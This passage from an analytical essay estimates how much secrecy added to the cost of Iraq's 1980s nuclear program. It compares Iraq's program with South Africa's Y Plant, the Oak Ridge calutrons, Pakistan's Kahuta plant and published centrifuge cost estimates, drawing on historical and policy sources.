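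An open program would also have faced the threat of bombing. Six weeks after the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein said that Iraq would build its next reactor underground and might build five or even ten, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2009). At the time, Iraq hoped that France would openly rebuild the destroyed reactor. The remark was partly bluster, and Iraq built none of these reactors, but it shows that he was considering burial and spares for a project that everyone knew about. An open weapons program might still have chosen a different kind of protection. A spare plant is less useful when the enemy knows where it is, so air defenses or thick concrete might have been better value.

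The Iraq Survey Group says Ash Sharqat was also meant to increase output, and Iraq's installation schedule supports this. In late 1988 or early 1989, Iraq planned to install half of Tarmiya's separators, then half of Ash Sharqat's, and then finish each plant in turn. Iraq would have had less reason to equip and run both plants if it had wanted Ash Sharqat only as a spare. Albright estimates that the two plants together could have made 25–100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year if they had worked properly.

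Early in 1990 Iraq changed its plan and decided to equip Tarmiya fully while keeping Ash Sharqat on standby until its separators arrived in the mid-1990s. The Iraqis told inspectors that equipping two sites at once was too difficult. Housing was scarce at Ash Sharqat, and Tarmiya was already short of trained people. These reasons are practical, so the change is little evidence of why Iraq originally planned Ash Sharqat as a copy of Tarmiya. It did make Ash Sharqat a poor backup for several years, because a plant without separators could not quickly take over from Tarmiya.

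The duplicate plant could have served all three purposes, but its cost should not be split equally among them. The cost is due to concealment only if Iraq would not have built the plant without the need to hide. If the extra output was reason enough to build it, an open program would have built it too. In that case none of the cost was due to concealment, even if Iraq's planners also valued having a hidden spare.

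### Whether the two plants looked alike

Published accounts disagree about how closely Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat resembled each other. Davis and Kay wrote in 1992 that Ash Sharqat had "identical buildings" and that Iraq had used the plans for Tarmiya to duplicate the entire facility. Kay later listed the two sites among Iraq's deceptions. In a passage quoted by the Middle East Policy Council, he wrote that Iraq had deliberately made buildings with the same plans and purposes "look different". Albright's account falls between these. He writes that the Iraqi contractor reused Tarmiya's plan to make construction easier, with some simple adjustments to the buildings and layout.

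All three could be right if the plants had the same interiors and somewhat different exteriors. The events of the war suggest that any disguise soon failed. Davis and Kay write that an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and that reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Large air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, the site with identical buildings. Davis and Kay do not say that analysts picked out Ash Sharqat by its resemblance to Tarmiya, but the order of events fits that explanation. If it is correct, reusing the plans saved design work but weakened secrecy.

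The disagreement has little effect on the cost estimate. Even if Kay's later account is correct, making the plants look different added only the cost of altering some walls and rearranging buildings. One of the three explanations must still account for the rest of the second plant's cost.

### What the copy adds to the premium

Let T be the program's total cost, including the copy, and let D be the cost of the copy. If the copy served only concealment, an open program could have had the same output for T − D. The copy alone then implies this premium:

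Premium from the copy = D ÷ (T − D)

If the program cost $10 billion in total and the copy of Tarmiya cost $2 billion, the premium is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. A $3 billion copy raises it to 43 percent. With a total of $5 billion and a $2 billion copy, the premium is 67 percent, but this leaves only $1 billion for the centrifuges, the weapon design, the laboratories at Tuwaitha and everything else. A $3 billion copy is impossible with a $5 billion total, because Tarmiya and the copy would together cost $6 billion. The total must be at least twice the cost of the copy, so the premium from a single full-price copy cannot exceed 100 percent.

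The duplicate plant adds nothing to the secrecy premium if Iraq wanted the extra capacity anyway, although one large plant might have been slightly cheaper than two small ones because it would need only one substation and one chemical works. It also adds nothing if it was insurance against attack and an open program would have spent the same amount on protection. If the open program instead spent $1 billion on air defenses and concrete in place of the $2 billion duplicate, it would cost $9 billion against the covert program's $10 billion, a premium of 11 percent.

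Iraq did not pay for a complete second plant, although all of these figures are calculated as if it had. When aircraft bombed Ash Sharqat, construction was about 80–90 percent complete, by Albright's estimate, and Iraq had installed no separators. Even a finished copy might have cost less than the original, because Iraq already had the drawings and the factories that made separator parts, and it could have learned from its mistakes at Tarmiya. However, the site was remote and the builders had no foreign firm to help them, which could have raised the cost.

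The table shows how much these points matter if Iraq built the copy only for concealment. The second row assumes a 20 percent saving on the second plant. The third assumes that buildings and utilities make up a quarter of a plant's price and that Iraq had finished 85 percent of them. The 20 percent saving and the one-quarter share are illustrative.

| What Iraq paid for the copy | Total $10 billion, plant $2 billion | Total $10 billion, plant $3 billion | Total $5 billion, plant $2 billion |
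|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 25 percent | 43 percent | 67 percent |
| 80 percent of full price | 19 percent | 32 percent | 47 percent |
| Unfinished buildings only | 4 percent | 7 percent | 9 percent |

The cost of the unfinished buildings can also be estimated from the Yugoslav contract. If Ash Sharqat was to cost the same $165 million, building 80–90 percent of it would have cost $132–149 million. For a total of $5–10 billion, that implies a premium of 1–3 percent. This is probably too low, because it uses a contract price for the copy and the inspectors' much higher prices for everything else. For Albright's figure of $1 billion for enrichment, the implied premium is 15–17 percent, but Albright wrote "more than" $1 billion, and a larger total would lower the percentage.

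For the program in 1991, about 17 percent is therefore a more reasonable upper limit for the copy than 67 percent. The true figure may well be close to zero, because the Iraq Survey Group reports two purposes for the copy, replacement and extra output, and neither is concealment. The higher percentages would apply only if Iraq had finished the second plant.

### The Osirak raid as a cause of cost

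Reiter writes that after the Osirak raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The program also went into hiding, but secrecy may not explain all of the 25-fold increase in cost, because the raid had other effects that did not involve hiding.

The raid on the Osirak reactor made Saddam Hussein want a bomb more. He had imprisoned Jaffar, who later headed the program, and after the raid he brought him back to work on it. The raid also destroyed the reactor, and Albright reports that Iraq tried to replace it but soon found that nobody would sell it another. That left enrichment, which Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, describes as a more difficult and time-consuming route to a weapon.

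Comparing Iraq's spending before and after the raid cannot isolate the cost of secrecy, because spending also grew for other reasons. One was a stronger wish for a bomb, but the counterfactual open program must have the same goal, so it would have included this spending too. Another was the loss of the reactor, but an open weapons program would have found it at least as hard to buy a new one. In Braut-Hegghammer's view, the raid triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. If so, most of the increase is the cost of having a weapons program at all.

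Spending per scientist doesn't measure the cost of concealment any better. It rose from $1.0 million to about $1.4 million by Reiter's figures, but a program that has moved from research to building factories will spend more per scientist whether or not it is concealed.

### Why secrecy does not explain the choice of EMIS

EMIS is an expensive way to enrich uranium. If Iraq chose it to avoid notice, its extra cost over a better method would belong in the secrecy premium and could be the largest part of it. Some evidence suggests that Iraq did choose it for this reason. Iraqi officials said they dropped gaseous diffusion partly because they feared attracting attention. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of his memoir, Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, at first opposed centrifuges because he thought buying foreign technology risked exposing the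 program.

But Iraq had many other reasons for choosing EMIS. Albright lists the advantages and drawbacks that Iraq identified in a 1981 comparison of methods, and other accounts add to the list. The table indicates whether each reason would have applied to an open program under the same embargo.

| Reason for choosing EMIS | Would it apply to an open program? |
|---|---|
| The United States had published much of the technology | Yes |
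| Iraq could make the main equipment for prototypes itself | Yes |
| The machines had no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers | Yes |
| One broken separator did not stop the others | Yes |
| Iraq had cheap electricity and idle hydroelectric plants | Yes |
| Jaffar had worked on particle accelerators in Europe | Yes |
| The main equipment was not on export control lists | Yes, because of the embargo |
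| Ordinary-looking purchases attracted little notice | No |

Only the last reason depends on secrecy, and it overlaps with the one above it. If a buyer attracts attention, suppliers may refuse to sell and foreign governments may learn about the program. A country with an open program would not mind foreign governments knowing, but suppliers might still refuse to sell to it. When Iraqi officials said they could not buy diffusion equipment without being noticed, they may have meant mainly that being noticed would lead suppliers to refuse them.

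Diffusion also had technical problems that an open program with the same engineers would have met. Iraq later declared that it had cancelled diffusion in 1989 because of the scale of the technology and manufacturing required. Hamza told Albright that the porous barrier clogged when the team tried to use uranium gas. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* adds that an attempt to copy foreign compressors failed.

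Hamza may be an unreliable source. Reiter notes that Husayn Kamil called Hamza a "professional liar" and that Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated his experiences. Hamza's objection to centrifuges is plausible, but it rests on his recollection alone, and centrifuges had already been judged too difficult in the 1981 comparison.

EMIS was also an odd choice for a state whose first concern was secrecy, because its plants are large and use a lot of electricity. According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies had assumed that they would detect such a project early, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected anyone to use a method from the 1940s. Their mistake helped Iraq hide the program for years. But there is no sign that Iraq was counting on this in 1981, so the fact that EMIS helped hide the program does not show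 that Iraq chose it for that purpose.

Centrifuges would have been far cheaper per kilogram, but Iraq made real progress with them only after German experts began helping in 1988, and an openly declared weapons program would have had little chance of getting that help. An open program would therefore most likely also have begun with EMIS, in which case the choice of technology adds nothing to the secrecy premium.

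### Why Iraq followed several routes at once

Iraq worked on EMIS, gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, chemical enrichment and lasers, and for some years also planned a secret reactor. Most of these projects had different purposes, although from outside they look like costly duplication.

Diffusion and chemical enrichment were mainly meant to supply EMIS with slightly enriched uranium, because a separator produces much more weapon-grade uranium from it than from natural uranium. By Albright's account, Tarmiya's design output was about 13 kilograms a year from natural uranium. An Iraqi study from 1987 put it at about 27 kilograms with uranium already enriched to 2.5 percent, and improvements to the second-stage machines might have raised that to 40–50 kilograms. A feeder plant could have doubled or tripled the output of an expensive plant. When diffusion faltered, Iraq turned to chemical enrichment,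 and by 1990 it hoped to make about five tons a year of uranium enriched to 4–8 percent. An open program would have had the same reason to build feeder plants.

Iraq's centrifuge program came later and owed much to a split in the atomic energy commission. A team led by Mahdi Obeidi, which had been working on diffusion, left the commission in 1987 and only then took up centrifuges. Inspectors attributed the split to personal conflict and to the team's belief that EMIS was moving too slowly. A second method was still a sensible reserve, because the EMIS separators were performing badly. The Wisconsin Project describes the laser work as a low-priority effort that Iraq reduced to a "watching brief" in 1987. The reactor project never got beyond theoretical studies, according to an IAEA report cited by Reiter.

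Iraq wasted some money on centrifuge machinery because it was rushing to buy before export controls tightened. In late 1988 it decided to build a centrifuge factory and order the machinery abroad, although it had no working prototype. Its engineers knew that the design would change and make some of the orders useless. But according to Albright, ordering early got them many key items before other governments understood what Iraq was doing and tightened controls. An open program that expected the same controls would also have hurried to buy, so this waste should be counted as a cost of embargo rather than secrecy.

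Deception and secrecy also saved Iraq the license fee for a chemical enrichment process, but no published source gives the amount. In a passage quoted by the Middle East Policy Council, Kay describes several years of talks with a French supplier, in which Iraq kept asking for a little more data before it could decide. Once Iraq had learned nearly everything about the process, it said the price was too high and then developed the method in secret.

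### Mismanagement as a rival explanation

The way Iraq was governed may explain the spending that secrecy does not. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that it was the main problem. Rulers like Saddam weaken state institutions to keep power for themselves, which leaves the state bad at planning, running and reviewing complicated technical projects. The ruler also cannot tell how the work is going, because he knows none of the science and his scientists pass on only selected news.

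Her account of Iraq illustrates each step. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell Saddam. They spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. When they could no longer hide the problem, they blamed an outside agency controlled by Saddam's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil. Saddam then put Kamil in charge of the program. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never did.

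Iraqi production records are consistent with this account. Albright calculates that in November 1990, Tarmiya's best month, its eight separators ran at about 5 percent of their design output. A year earlier, a machine at Tuwaitha had produced a few grams of uranium enriched to more than 20 percent. The records show that the program never reached that level again, which fits Hamza's claim that the purpose was to quiet Jaffar's critics. But inexperienced engineers working with a difficult machine would also be expected to produce little, so the records are not enough to determine whether bad management or technical difficulty was the cause.

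Mismanagement affects the premium less than it affects the total, if the analyst assumes the open program would have been run just as badly. If a covert program costs $10 billion and its open counterpart $8 billion, with 30 percent of the money in both wasted through poor management, the premium is 25 percent. If the analyst instead compares the covert program with a well-run open one, the open cost falls to $5.6 billion and the apparent premium rises to 79 percent, more than two-thirds of which is due to mismanagement rather than concealment. The open program used for comparison must therefore belong to the same state, with the same ruler and the same rival agencies.

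The years before the raid suggest that secrecy was not the root of Iraq's management problems. Iraq's main project then was a declared reactor with French engineers on site. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* quotes Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the country's pursuit of a weapons capability in that period was "both directionless and disorganized". Libya had comparable trouble, unrelated to secrecy, with a Soviet-supplied research reactor, whose pipes clogged with sand because the staff could not filter the cooling water. Secrecy could still have made Iraq's management worse, because a hidden program has few outside experts to question its progress reports and its scientists cannot publish results for others to check.

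The work began to go better after Kamil took over, although the program stayed secret. The change in management may explain the improvement, but so may the equipment that Kamil bought from Germany and other countries, ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. The takeover therefore doesn't clearly separate the effects of bad management from those of secrecy.

The rule may have added a large concealment cost that nobody has estimated. If Saddam imposed it because he feared leaks, some of the slow and expensive work that Iraqis did at home in the 1980s counts as a cost of concealment, but none of it does if he wanted Iraq to be self-reliant. Braut-Hegghammer does not give his reason. The rule cannot have been absolute, since Iraq hired the Yugoslav firm for Tarmiya before Kamil took over.

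### Records that could decide between the explanations

These questions are mostly about motives, so the best evidence would be documents written when Iraq made its decisions. Later explanations are less reliable because Iraqi officials gave them to inspectors they had already misled. Detailed records of the EMIS program have survived, including a building contract, an installation study and monthly progress reports that Albright used.

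More evidence may exist in the collection of papers that inspectors seized in 1991. Iraqi forces took most of the papers back for about six hours, and Iraq later admitted removing documents during that time, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of the agency's reports. The missing documents came from the group that designed the weapon. EMIS belonged to a different group, so its planning papers may still be in the collection. The table lists what to look for.

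| Record | What would point to concealment | What would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| The 1987 decision to build Ash Sharqat | Fear that foreigners would discover Tarmiya | A production target that needed two plants, or fear of air raids |
| Instructions to the builders of Ash Sharqat | Orders to change how the buildings looked | Changes that only made construction easier |
| The original 1981 comparison of enrichment methods | A lower rank for methods that might expose the program | A ranking based on skills, electricity and export controls |
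| Papers on the end of gaseous diffusion | Orders canceled for fear of notice | Failed barriers and compressors, or refusals by suppliers |
| Saddam's rule against foreign help | Fear of leaks | A wish for self-reliance |

Separate accounts for Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat would be just as useful, because they would replace the assumed prices in the premium calculation. Spending on the centrifuge program may be harder to reconstruct. FAS reports that the IAEA was uncertain how much outside help the nuclear program had received because Iraqi documents were missing, and centrifuges were the part of the program that relied most on foreign experts.

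## Comparing the cost, staff and duration of nuclear programs

Iraq's motives may stay uncertain until more of its records become public. We can also estimate the concealment premium without knowing them, by comparing the cost of Iraq's program with that of less secretive programs and considering how much of the difference secrecy could explain.

### How to match two programs

The method starts with each program's cost per unit of annual output. The analyst then adjusts for scale, technology, wages and inflation, because these affect cost whether or not a program hides. Whatever difference remains is a ratio with three parts:

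Remaining cost ratio = (1 + covert program's premium) ÷ (1 + comparison program's premium) × the effect of all other differences

Suppose the covert program still costs 1.5 times as much per unit as the comparison program after the adjustments. If the comparison program hid nothing and the two were otherwise identical, the secrecy premium is 50 percent. If bad management also raised the covert program's cost by 20 percent, the premium falls to 25 percent (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Most of the differences that are hard to measure, such as inexperience and mismanagement, also raise the covert program's cost, so analysts usually treat the remaining gap as an upper bound on the premium.

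The secrecy premium can exceed this bound if the comparison program was also secret, or if the covert program had an advantage that nobody adjusted for, such as a stolen design. For example, if the covert program cost 1.5 times as much as a comparison program whose own secrecy added 20 percent to its cost, the covert program's premium is 80 percent (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

The first problem affects every comparison because almost all weapons programs were secret to some degree, though they differed in what they hid and from whom.

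| Program | What it hid | Who it hid from |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1982–1991 | Its enrichment plants and their purpose | Satellites, intelligence services, exporters and inspectors |
| South Africa, 1971–1990 | Its weapons work, and the purpose of an enrichment plant it had announced | Foreign governments, but not inspectors, whom it did not admit to the plant before 1991 |
| Pakistan, from the mid-1970s | Its enrichment plant at Kahuta and the purpose of its purchases | Exporters and foreign governments |
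| Oak Ridge calutron plant, 1943–1945 | The whole project | Enemy states and the American public |

### South Africa's announced plant and hidden purpose

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The program was secret, but the government did not hide its most expensive part, a uranium enrichment plant. According to a history by the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, the government announced the plant in 1970 because too many people already knew about the project. It said the plant was for commercial fuel. The Y Plant, as it was known, stood next to the country's main nuclear research center. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, writes that the plant's designers meant it to make weapon-grade uranium.

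This makes the Y Plant a better comparison for Iraq than its history of secrecy suggests. South Africa did not have to disguise the building or build a spare in case someone found the first, but it did face import restrictions. For example, its engineers had to develop their own compressor shaft seals when they could not buy them abroad. Estimating the extra cost of secrecy requires a comparison with an open weapons program under the same embargo, and a visible plant with no inspectors and limited access to foreign equipment is close to that.

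South Africa took more trouble to hide its work on the bombs. The arms company Armscor built them in a plain building with a "Workshop" sign, inside a vehicle-testing site. Even so, Dan Smith, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in the preface to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) that most analysts in the 1980s assumed a weapons program existed. Robert Kelley, who wrote the study, was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the weapon designs.

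Stumpf (1995), who ran the state Atomic Energy Corporation, put the program's total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million. He contrasted this with the vast sums reported for Iraq and argued that expense would not necessarily stop other countries. He had some interest in making the program look modest. His dollar figure is also probably too low because he used the 1995 exchange rate, when a rand was worth about 29 cents. The rand had been worth more than a dollar in 1980 and was still worth about 40 cents at the end of the decade. At one dollar to the rand, a high rate for the decade as a whole, the program cost $680 million, or about $0.9 billion in 1992 dollars.

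It is also uncertain how much of the enrichment work Stumpf's total includes. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the weapons program's operating budget at about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20–25 million by the end. New laboratories and improvements to the old building cost another 36 million. If the budget grew steadily, operating and building costs came to roughly 180 million rand for 1981–1989. That leaves about 500 million of Stumpf's total for other things, so it probably includes much of the enrichment work. It may leave out the construction of the Y Plant, which began in 1971 and was complete by March 1977.

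South Africa's program had a small staff. The Institute for Science and International Security counts about 100 people in the weapons program in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, about half of whom worked directly on weapons. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) gives 70 rising to 230, and says about 400 people worked directly on the program over its whole life. Both counts exclude the people who enriched the uranium. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) says 250 people ran the Y Plant in three shifts. Adding them to the larger weapons count gives about 550 people at the peak. This total still omits suppliers, builders and many researchers, so it is more comparable to the count of 7,000 for Iraq's two main nuclear organizations than to the count of 27,000, which may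 include factory workers.

The Y Plant's output fell short of its design. Its designers planned for 10,000–15,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive converts to 60–90 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Later improvements raised the theoretical capacity to 20,000 SWU, but losses kept the plant well below that. In August 1979 a runaway chemical reaction in the process gas shut it down, and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. Over about twelve years it made roughly 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent, an average of about 33 kilograms a year. Part of the shortfall arose because the plant spent some of its time making reactor fuel.

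South Africa's program was cheap despite poor management. Kelley describes 20 years of irregular progress, in which scientists, engineers, politicians and soldiers often worked toward conflicting goals. The armed forces seem to have had little interest in the weapons. South Africa still made several bombs for less than a billion dollars, so poor management alone is unlikely to explain why Iraq's program cost so much more. South Africa may have limited the cost of poor management by concentrating on one enrichment method and a simple type of bomb.

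### The wartime calutron plant at Oak Ridge

South Africa used its own enrichment method, in which uranium gas mixed with hydrogen spins through small fixed tubes. Iraq used calutrons, and the best comparison with the same technology is Y-12, the plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. Its builders hid it from Germany, Japan and the American public, but they did not have to deceive inspectors or evade an embargo.

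Wellerstein's breakdown of Manhattan Project spending puts the cost of Y-12 at about $478 million through the end of 1945, or about $3.7 billion in 1992 dollars when adjusted for consumer prices. Both figures exclude the value of the silver that the US Treasury lent for the magnet coils because copper was scarce. The plant employed about 22,000 people at its peak and had about 1,150 calutrons by the end of 1945.

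The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nearly all of it had passed through these machines, most of it in the final year before the attack. If the 64 kilograms is treated as one year's output, the cost was about $1.5 billion for each 25 kilograms of annual output. The inspectors put the cost of Tarmiya at $2–3 billion, and it was designed to produce 15–30 kilograms a year, so the equivalent cost was $1.7–5.0 billion. On these figures, Iraq paid roughly 15 to 240 percent more for the same annual output.

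Several adjustments would change this gap:

- **Wages:** Labor was cheaper in Iraq. If labor made up half of Y-12's cost, and Iraqi labor cost a third as much, the same plant in Iraq would have been a third cheaper. The gap would then be about 70 to 415 percent.
- **Haste:** The United States built Y-12 in a hurry and before it knew how well calutrons would work. A slower open program would probably have cost less, which also widens the gap.
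- **Scale:** Y-12 was far larger than Tarmiya. A small American plant would have cost more per kilogram, which narrows the gap.

Y-12 cost about $3.2 million per calutron in 1992 dollars, including buildings and operation. The inspectors' estimate for Tarmiya works out at $22–33 million for each of its 90 planned separators, seven to ten times as much. Concealment seems unlikely to account for the difference, since the disguised parts of the plant were mostly cables, filters and rough castings. Inexperience and small production runs would explain some of it, but more likely the rest arose because the inspectors' estimate was too high. At Y-12's cost per machine, 90 separators would have cost about $290 million, not far above the $200 million minimum that the Office of Technology Assessment gave for a calutron plant of similar output.

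Iraq's engineers expected each separator to produce 170–330 grams of highly enriched uranium a year, while Y-12's machines averaged about 56 grams in the plant's first productive year. Late starts for some machines lowered Y-12's figure a little, but toward the end of the war Oak Ridge raised its calutrons' output by feeding them partly enriched uranium from other plants. Either Iraq had a much better machine or its engineers were too optimistic. At Y-12's rate, 90 separators would have made about 5 kilograms a year, and a bomb would have taken five years.

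### Kahuta and the price of a small centrifuge plant

Pakistan keeps its nuclear program's accounts secret, so we cannot reliably calculate a cost per kilogram for its secret plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified US documents, recounts how the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch centrifuge plant in the mid-1970s. Within a few years, Pakistan had bought dual-use equipment from foreign suppliers and used it to build the Kahuta plant.

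A low total for Pakistan's program would not prove that concealment cost little. The stolen design spared Pakistan years of research, and an openly declared weapons program could not have bought a license for the same technology. Any cost comparison would have to add the value of the design to what Pakistan spent. Otherwise, the savings from theft would make the cost of concealment look smaller than it was.

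Pakistan also faced less determined opponents than Iraq might have. The United States and its allies tried to stop or slow the program, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. A state has less need to hide its program carefully when governments that find it are unlikely to destroy it.

Engineers' estimates are a better guide to the cost of a small centrifuge plant. In *Nth Power Evaluation*, a once-secret Oak Ridge study, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) considered how a country without nuclear weapons might build such a plant. They estimated that a plant producing 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would cost about $43.5 million to build and $4.5 million a year to run. In 1992 dollars, that is about $200 million to build and $20 million a year to run. More advanced centrifuges might cut these costs by as much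 as 75 percent.

The study also considered how hard it would be to hide the plant:

- **Space:** The plant would cover three-quarters of an acre at most. Its builders could lower the roof from the usual three stories at little extra cost, although the building would then take up more ground.
- **Power:** It would need 0.5–8.4 megawatts, depending on the type of centrifuge.
- **Waste:** A year's leftover uranium would fit in a few ten-ton cylinders, which workers could store inside the plant.

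On this evidence, physically disguising a plant would add almost nothing to its cost in an industrial country. Levin and colleagues made two exceptions. A country with little industry might need costly underground construction, because even a three-story building would stand out. And if a country had no uranium ore of its own, adequate inspection would probably make a secret plant impossible. Disguising the building would not remove this obstacle, because inspectors can follow imported uranium. Iraq partly avoided the problem by mining its own.

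Kemp (2014) makes the strongest case that covert enrichment can be cheap. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he reviews the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and argues that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s model without foreign help or controlled materials, and that outsiders would find it very hard to detect. In a passage reproduced in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp estimates that a plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million in 2014, or about $12 million in 1992 dollars. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and one diesel generator could power it. By contrast, the wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people.

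Some historical evidence supports this. In the early 1960s, a team of no more than 15 people at the American company Union Carbide learned to make centrifuges and ran a linked group of them at 80 percent efficiency within 15 months, according to the National Security Archive. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

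However, some of these examples don't involve hiding from the outside world. West German and Dutch centrifuge research was unclassified in 1960, and the Union Carbide team worked for the US government, with American industry as its supplier. The team also started from a design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, had helped develop as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Iraq's centrifuge engineers had none of these advantages at first, and made real progress only after German experts arrived.

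Kemp's figure also limits the extra cost of secrecy in dollars, but not as a percentage. If a covert plant costs $20 million, hiding it cannot have added more than $20 million. But the same plant might have cost $18 million in the open, a premium of 11 percent, or $5 million, a premium of 300 percent. His figure therefore refutes the claim that a hidden program must cost billions, although secrecy could still multiply a small cost several times.

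### Cost and staff for the same annual output

The table puts the programs on a common scale of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, in 1992 dollars. For Iraq, it uses only Tarmiya's design output because the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat had no separators. The rows for Y-12, Tarmiya and the two centrifuge estimates cover an enrichment plant, while the others cover a whole weapons program.

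| Program | Output used | Cost per 25 kg a year | People per 25 kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, total of $5–10 billion | Designed | $4.2–17 billion | 5,800–45,000 |
| Iraq, total of $1 billion | Designed | $0.8–1.7 billion | 5,800–45,000 |
| Tarmiya, at the inspectors' price | Designed | $1.7–5.0 billion | Unknown |
| Oak Ridge calutron plant | Achieved | $1.5 billion | 8,600 |
| South Africa | Designed | $50–370 million | 150–230 |
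| South Africa | Achieved | $140–670 million | 410 |
| Centrifuge plant, Levin and colleagues | Estimated | $100 million to build | Not included |
| Centrifuge plant, Kemp | Estimated | $12 million | A few dozen |

Iraq has no row for achieved output because it made no useful quantity of highly enriched uranium.

The table includes a row for a $1 billion total because several estimates now conflict with the inspectors' range. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, political scientist Hymans's account of why nuclear programs fail, puts Iraq's spending at roughly $1 billion, close to Albright's figure for enrichment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) implies a figure in between, $2–4 billion. It says that Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal open program, which it prices at about $200 million.

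The range for Iraq is so wide that the comparison with South Africa puts almost no limit on the secrecy premium. Based on the designed output of both programs, Iraq's cost per kilogram was between 2 and more than 300 times South Africa's. The premium could be at most about 120 percent at the low end of that range, but could exceed 30,000 percent at the high end. Much of the difference in cost must come from Iraq's use of several enrichment methods, its weaker industry and different ways of counting costs.

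Staff numbers avoid the problems with exchange rates and prices, and they suggest a smaller role for secrecy. Y-12 needed about 8,600 people for each 25 kilograms of annual output. The equivalent figure for Iraq is 5,800–11,700, based on a count of 7,000 people in its two main organizations, which also designed weapons and worked on other enrichment methods. The comparison is rough because Y-12's staff were mostly running a finished plant while Iraq's were mostly developing one, but it gives no sign that secrecy made a calutron program need several times as many people.

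Technology seems to matter more than concealment throughout the table. Kemp's centrifuge plant and Y-12 differ in cost by a factor of about 120, and neither plant's cost includes deceiving inspectors.

### Why later programs took longer

A covert program might take longer as well as cost more. Hymans counts seventeen projects in which leaders clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Iran's outcome was still open when he wrote. One very slow program could raise an average of three cases by several years, but the lower success rate also suggests that later projects had more difficulty.

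The slowdown is surprising because later programs could use published science and better equipment. Hymans attributes it to how programs were managed. In the early successful programs, scientists and engineers controlled their own work, and national feeling kept them committed. Most later projects took place in states where a single ruler could overrule officials at will. Such rulers reward flattery over competence and interfere more in technical decisions the more they want a bomb.

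Hymans supports this argument with the case of China, which seems at first to contradict it. China was poor, isolated and under Mao's personal rule, yet it tested a device nine years after it began, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits the project's director, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from political demands. China's nuclear submarine project lacked that protection and stalled during the Cultural Revolution. Wealth explains success less well, since the countries that succeeded were on average poorer per person when they started than the countries that failed.

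Hymans does not think the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused the slowdown by forcing states to work around inspections and export bans. He argues that these controls were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was already clear by then. Iraq's experience supports him on inspections, which it evaded at little cost. But he may be too quick to dismiss export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, to 1975, close to the start of the slowdown. Those controls had many gaps, but a state that could no longer buy a complete plant had to build one itself.

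His comparison counts against the idea that secrecy alone makes programs slow, because the early programs were secret too. The United States hid its project from almost everyone and tested a bomb within a few years. After 1970, the kind of country involved, its access to foreign technology and the kind of secrecy it needed all changed together, so the ten extra years cannot all be attributed to secrecy.

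Hymans finds that bombs have become harder to build, while Kemp finds that enrichment has become easier. Both can be right if centrifuges are now simple to build but a weapons program is hard to organize. A few dozen capable technicians might build Kemp's plant if nobody interfered with them, but Saddam Hussein's government interfered with its engineers.

### What delay costs

Delay adds to a program's cost when expenses such as salaries, guards and maintenance continue regardless of progress. If these come to $50 million a year, a program that takes seventeen years instead of seven costs an extra $500 million. With other costs of $1 billion either way, the total rises from $1.35 billion to $1.85 billion, or 37 percent. This is the most that secrecy could have added through delay in this example, since it assumes that secrecy caused all ten extra years.

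Money tied up in unfinished facilities also has a cost. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a state that spends $1 billion on equipment and then waits ten more years to use it gives up about $630 million in interest. Governments rarely record this expense, so the totals above do not include it.

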